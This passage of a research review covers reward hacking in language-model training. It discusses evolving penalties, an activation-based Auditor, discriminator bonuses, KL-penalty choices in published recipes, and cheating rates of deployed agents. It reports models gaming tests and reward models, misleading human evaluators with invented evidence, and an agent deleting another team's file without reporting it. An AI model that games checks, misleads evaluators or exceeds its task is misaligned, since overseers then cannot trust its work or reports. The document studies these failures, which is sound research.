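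In these experiments, an artificial attack supplied the new training pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead used exploits that a policy had discovered during its own training. The policy wrote replies for a mental health counsellor, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The researchers trained a new reward model on about 30,000 original comparisons and 15,000 added ones in which the worse reply contained a known exploit. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its score on an external benchmark again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of the exploits it used were new.

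This is evidence against relying on a single refresh, but it is weaker evidence about fresh human labels, because nobody labelled the added pairs. The preferred reply was one that had no known exploit and a high score from the old reward model, so the old model's other errors could carry over to the new one. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

### Adding a second evaluator

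Baldo and colleagues' main method keeps the original reward model and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers, along with their scores, and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, as a written description. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer matches it any more.

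The researchers tested the method on counselling and creative writing, using external benchmarks as the measure of true quality. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average over the last quarter of training.

| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, late | With penalties, best | With penalties, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
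| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The improvement in the best checkpoint is more impressive than the improvement in the late checkpoint, because early stopping could not have produced it. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The method can only react to exploits that have already appeared and that a language model flags as undesirable. "Okay" spread just as fast with the penalties as without them until the list included a penalty for it. Because the language model writes the penalties, an error that it also judges acceptable would never receive one.

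Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use the reward model's internal activations to detect exploits. First, a policy, the Hacker, learns to get high rewards from a frozen reward model, while a small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell its exploits from good answers. The good examples are answers that people preferred and that passed task-specific checks. The exploits are Hacker answers that score above the preferred answer but whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's do. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor classifies its answers as genuine.

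The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

reward × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ.

With γ = 2, the Auditor's average outputs of 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits would preserve 79% and 4% of the reward, respectively. Multiplying the reward in this way works only if it has a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry training does not provide one, and if an exploit's reward is negative, shrinking it towards zero would increase it.

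The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Passed hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
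| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced both exploits but made the policy less helpful and worse at coding. The Auditor reduced both exploits much further, with almost no loss in helpfulness or coding performance. These results come from task metrics and model judges, without human raters.

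Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage over retraining to its continuous monitoring of the policy. But the Auditor is frozen during policy training, like the retrained reward model, so a policy could learn to evade it too. Its access to the reward model's activations is a more likely explanation. High-scoring exploits and good answers had nearly equal rewards (0.89 and 0.91 on average) but different activations. The Auditor worked less well on types of exploit it wasn't trained on. When trained on sycophancy, it detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa. But when it was trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, detection was often little better than chance.

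### Keeping the evaluator from learning too fast

A discriminator can adapt to the policy throughout training without new human labels, because it only has to distinguish the policy's outputs from existing data. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used one to train a model that plays chords under a live melody. The learned reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, and policies exploited it by repeating a few safe chords. All the reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty towards a model that sees the whole melody in advance, but the penalty did not prevent this exploitation.

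If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a chord sequence comes from the data, the policy receives a bonus of −log(1 − D). For a perfectly trained discriminator, this equals

log(1 + probability in the data / probability under the policy).

Like a KL penalty, the bonus discourages sequences that the policy produces too often. But the bonus can't fall below zero, so a sequence that never occurs in the data only loses its bonus, whereas a KL penalty for it could be unlimited.

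If the discriminator learns too quickly, it can easily identify everything the policy produces. The bonus is then near zero for every sequence and doesn't show which ones are better. Frequent updates also keep changing the reward. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 policy updates, and afterwards only when the average bonus over the last three policy updates exceeded 1. A perfectly trained discriminator never gives an average bonus above log 2, or 0.69, so an average above 1 indicates that the discriminator has fallen behind the policy. They updated the discriminator only 67 times over 1,000 policy updates.

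Beigi et al. used a similar rule for their Auditor. In their remedy, He et al. did the reverse and trained the inference network almost to convergence before each model update. This is safe in a VAE because both networks maximise the same ELBO, so a better inference network gives the model a more accurate objective. But a discriminator and a policy have conflicting objectives, and improving one can leave the other without a useful signal.

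Adding the discriminator raised the diversity score from 20.8 to 26.6 on test melodies, close to the 27.9 of human-written chords. The melody note belonged to the current chord 49.7% of the time, up from 47.6% without the discriminator. Doubling the weight of the bonus lowered this figure to 45.6%, because the policy then favoured realistic chords over ones that fitted the melody.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and with an earlier one without a discriminator. They rated the new system significantly higher for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. However, the earlier system was trained on less data and lacked a term that encourages variety, so the discriminator may not account for the whole difference.

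A discriminator measures resemblance to existing data, not quality. This suits music, where a large collection of human work contains examples of variety. When the best answers to a task would be better than anything in the data, a discriminator could penalise them for being unusual.

### When the policy changes the evaluator's judgement

All these methods are meant to imitate human evaluators, whom a policy may learn to mislead. This failure has no counterpart in variational inference, where the inference network can make the bound a poor estimate of the log-likelihood, but its output does not affect the log-likelihood itself. In RLHF, the policy's answers can change what people judge to be correct, and those judgements may be the only available measure of success.

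Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with rewards from either a reward model for this task or a general one fitted to public chatbot comparisons. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who usually write only a few simple tests. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

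Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but people approved more of the outputs. The last two columns show how often people approved outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
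| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators did not seem to try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

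If this effect is real, collecting more labels of the same kind could make a reward model worse. If each rater independently approves a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, as in the first row, a majority of five raters would approve it 77% of the time. At the earlier rate of 41%, the same vote would have reduced the error to 33%.

The evidence for the effect is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial, and they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' run with correctness as the reward doesn't resolve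 the criticism, because it tests the optimiser but not the learned rewards.

The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The outputs may well have misled the original evaluators, but a faulty reward could have produced those outputs. It is unclear how often a sound training setup would produce similarly misleading ones.

Even if the effect is common, more careful judgements could correct some of it. The correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people with more time could find the errors that misled others in three minutes. A developer could collect fewer labels and make each one more carefully. This would not help on tasks so difficult that even careful experts cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

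## What published training recipes and deployed models show

Developers of large language models have to set the KL penalty without access to the true reward. Some publish their settings, but their reports rarely isolate the penalty's effect.

### Who keeps the penalty

*GLM-4.5* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) are technical reports on large open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics that a small team trained on two GPUs. The table compares these three reports with NVIDIA's report on long training runs that use reference resets.

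| Recipe | Source of reward | KL penalty | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GLM-4.5*, reasoning stage | Mostly automatic checks | None | None |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Correct answer × correct format | None | GPU memory |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks, a reward model for general ones | Varies by subject, weak or absent for mathematics | Better results |
| NVIDIA's long runs | Mostly automatic checks | β = 0.0001, with resets | More varied outputs |

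Ackermann and colleagues add the open model Olmo to those that omit the penalty for rule-based rewards. They attribute the trend to evidence that the penalty slows training and may not improve the results. The Aryabhata team, however, omitted it because computing it requires a second model in memory, and their GPUs didn't have room for both.

The penalties that remain are often tiny. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, was trained with a penalty weight of β = 0.001 (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR*). At that weight, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty would deter hardly any exploit. It can still slow learning, because when every answer in a group earns the same reward, the only gradient left comes from the penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

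DeepSeek has also corrected its estimate of the penalty. Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different divergence (see the section on biased estimates). *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies each token's K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Differentiating this product gives the correct gradient for that token's divergence.

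The correction matters most for tokens that the policy makes far less likely than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.1%. The old estimator pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of 99. The new one uses a weight of log 100, or about 4.6, if the policy has barely changed since it generated the answer. DeepSeek says the old estimator's very large weights cause noisy updates and unstable training.

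### Reliable checkers and learned rewards

If a checker is nearly always right, a policy that raises its score is usually giving better answers, so a KL penalty mostly holds back useful changes. DeepSeek's experience with mathematics fits this argument, as do the controlled tests in which the penalty lowered accuracy under a rule-based reward.

Even a perfect checker covers only the training problems. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked. When they continued training without penalising divergence from an earlier model, the training reward kept rising but accuracy on the competition problems fell. Penalising divergence from the peak model with a weight of 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped further learning. Penalising divergence from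 the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Adding a correct answer from the peak model to each group of samples gave better results. This directly rewards the policy for solutions it might otherwise abandon, whereas the KL penalty does little to preserve them. A policy trained without the penalty can therefore still lose these solutions, but keeping the penalty didn't solve that problem in this experiment either.

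The argument for a KL penalty is stronger when a reward model or a judge supplies the score, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty there risks reward hacking. Published practice is less clear in these cases. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent and general tasks in one training stage, and a reward model scores the general ones with a separate rubric for each prompt. Mathematics is the only domain it singles out when discussing the penalty, so we can't tell whether the general tasks had a stronger one. *GLM-4.5* uses rules, human preferences and AI feedback in its general stage, but doesn't mention a KL penalty in describing that stage.

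The GLM team looked for reward hacking when training the model to follow instructions. The reward came from fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that wrote critiques. Over about 1,000 steps, scores on an external benchmark rose along with the reward, and the team saw no clear evidence of hacking, which it credits to the mix of feedback. This is encouraging, but a longer run could still have led to hacking, and a benchmark can miss the same failures as the reward.

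Even a strong penalty may preserve behaviour learned in earlier reward optimisation. DeepSeek first trains specialist models with large-scale reinforcement learning, then trains the final model on their answers, and then runs another round of reinforcement learning. If a specialist learned an exploit and passed it on, the reference for that last round would probably produce it too, and the penalty would help preserve it.

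### What else limits the policy

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually keep other limits on training. Both *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Aryabhata 2* clip their updates, but the limit resets with each batch. If a token's probability could rise by at most 20% per batch, 25 batches could still raise it from 1% to 95%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that clipping does not strictly enforce the limit even within a batch, because updates for other tokens can still move a clipped token's probability further.

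Some KL penalties also limit change only over short periods. In its GRPO baseline, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, with β = 0.04. Without this penalty, small models trained from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each task, made more errors as training went on. The penalty stabilised training, but it does not limit the policy's total change because its reference moves with every batch.

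DeepSeek also guards against stale data by ignoring a below-average answer if the policy has moved too far from the version that produced it, since learning from such answers can destabilise training. A small learning rate also slows the policy's drift, and stopping early limits how far it goes.

Developers can also improve the reward itself. In the second phase of its mathematics training, the GLM team used only problems with verified answers. For science, a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice questions worked better than data of mixed quality. Faults such as mixed languages and endless repetition often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs, so ordinary training rarely samples them. The team therefore collected prompts that were likely to trigger these faults and penalised the faults when they appeared.

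### Cheating by finished models

These measures have not stopped finished models from gaming automatic checks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

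| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in these rates mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

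The test also counts behaviour other than tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agents are not learning during the test, so the rates don't measure how far a policy exploited its training reward. They show that finished models still take shortcuts that satisfy a task's wording or its checks while defeating its purpose. Training on a flawed proxy could have taught them to do this. Faisal also cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

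The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in those tests tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, though nobody told them to. AISI counted any action that broke a test's rules or went beyond its scope, and used an automated monitor to look for such actions in the record of each run. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

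Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of runs without an incident, so we can't calculate a rate.

### Why the rates don't identify a cause

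The KL penalty's effect is hard to identify from these rates because the developers of most leading models don't publish their training recipes. The two highest rates belong to closed models. The public recipes don't suggest a simple pattern. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), open-weight models from Z.ai, NVIDIA and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. Z.ai dropped the penalty from GLM-4.5's reasoning stage, whereas NVIDIA kept a small one in its long runs. Both companies described these recipes in 2025 reports, and the tested models may have been trained quite differently.

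Models also differ in their size, training data, checkers and safety training. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as any Gemini 4 model, although the same company made them all. Even a correlation between penalties and cheating could mislead, because a developer whose models often cheat might strengthen the penalty in response, which would make strong penalties look harmful.

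A model's cheating rate also depends on its situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. The experiments changed what the agents saw but not their training, so differences in training can't explain these changes.

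Results vary just as widely between tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of programming tasks. The later Claude Opus 4.7 tried in only 9.1% of AISI's cybersecurity runs. AISI found more cheating in OpenAI's models than in Anthropic's, but the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test all belong to newer OpenAI models. Results also depend on the detection method. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

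Zhidongxi reports that AISI believes cheating depends largely on the specific techniques used in training, including alignment training, and not only on a model's capability. To test whether the KL penalty is one of those techniques, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with different penalties and give them the same tasks. Gray Swan and AISI test the models that developers provide, which differ in too many other ways for that comparison.
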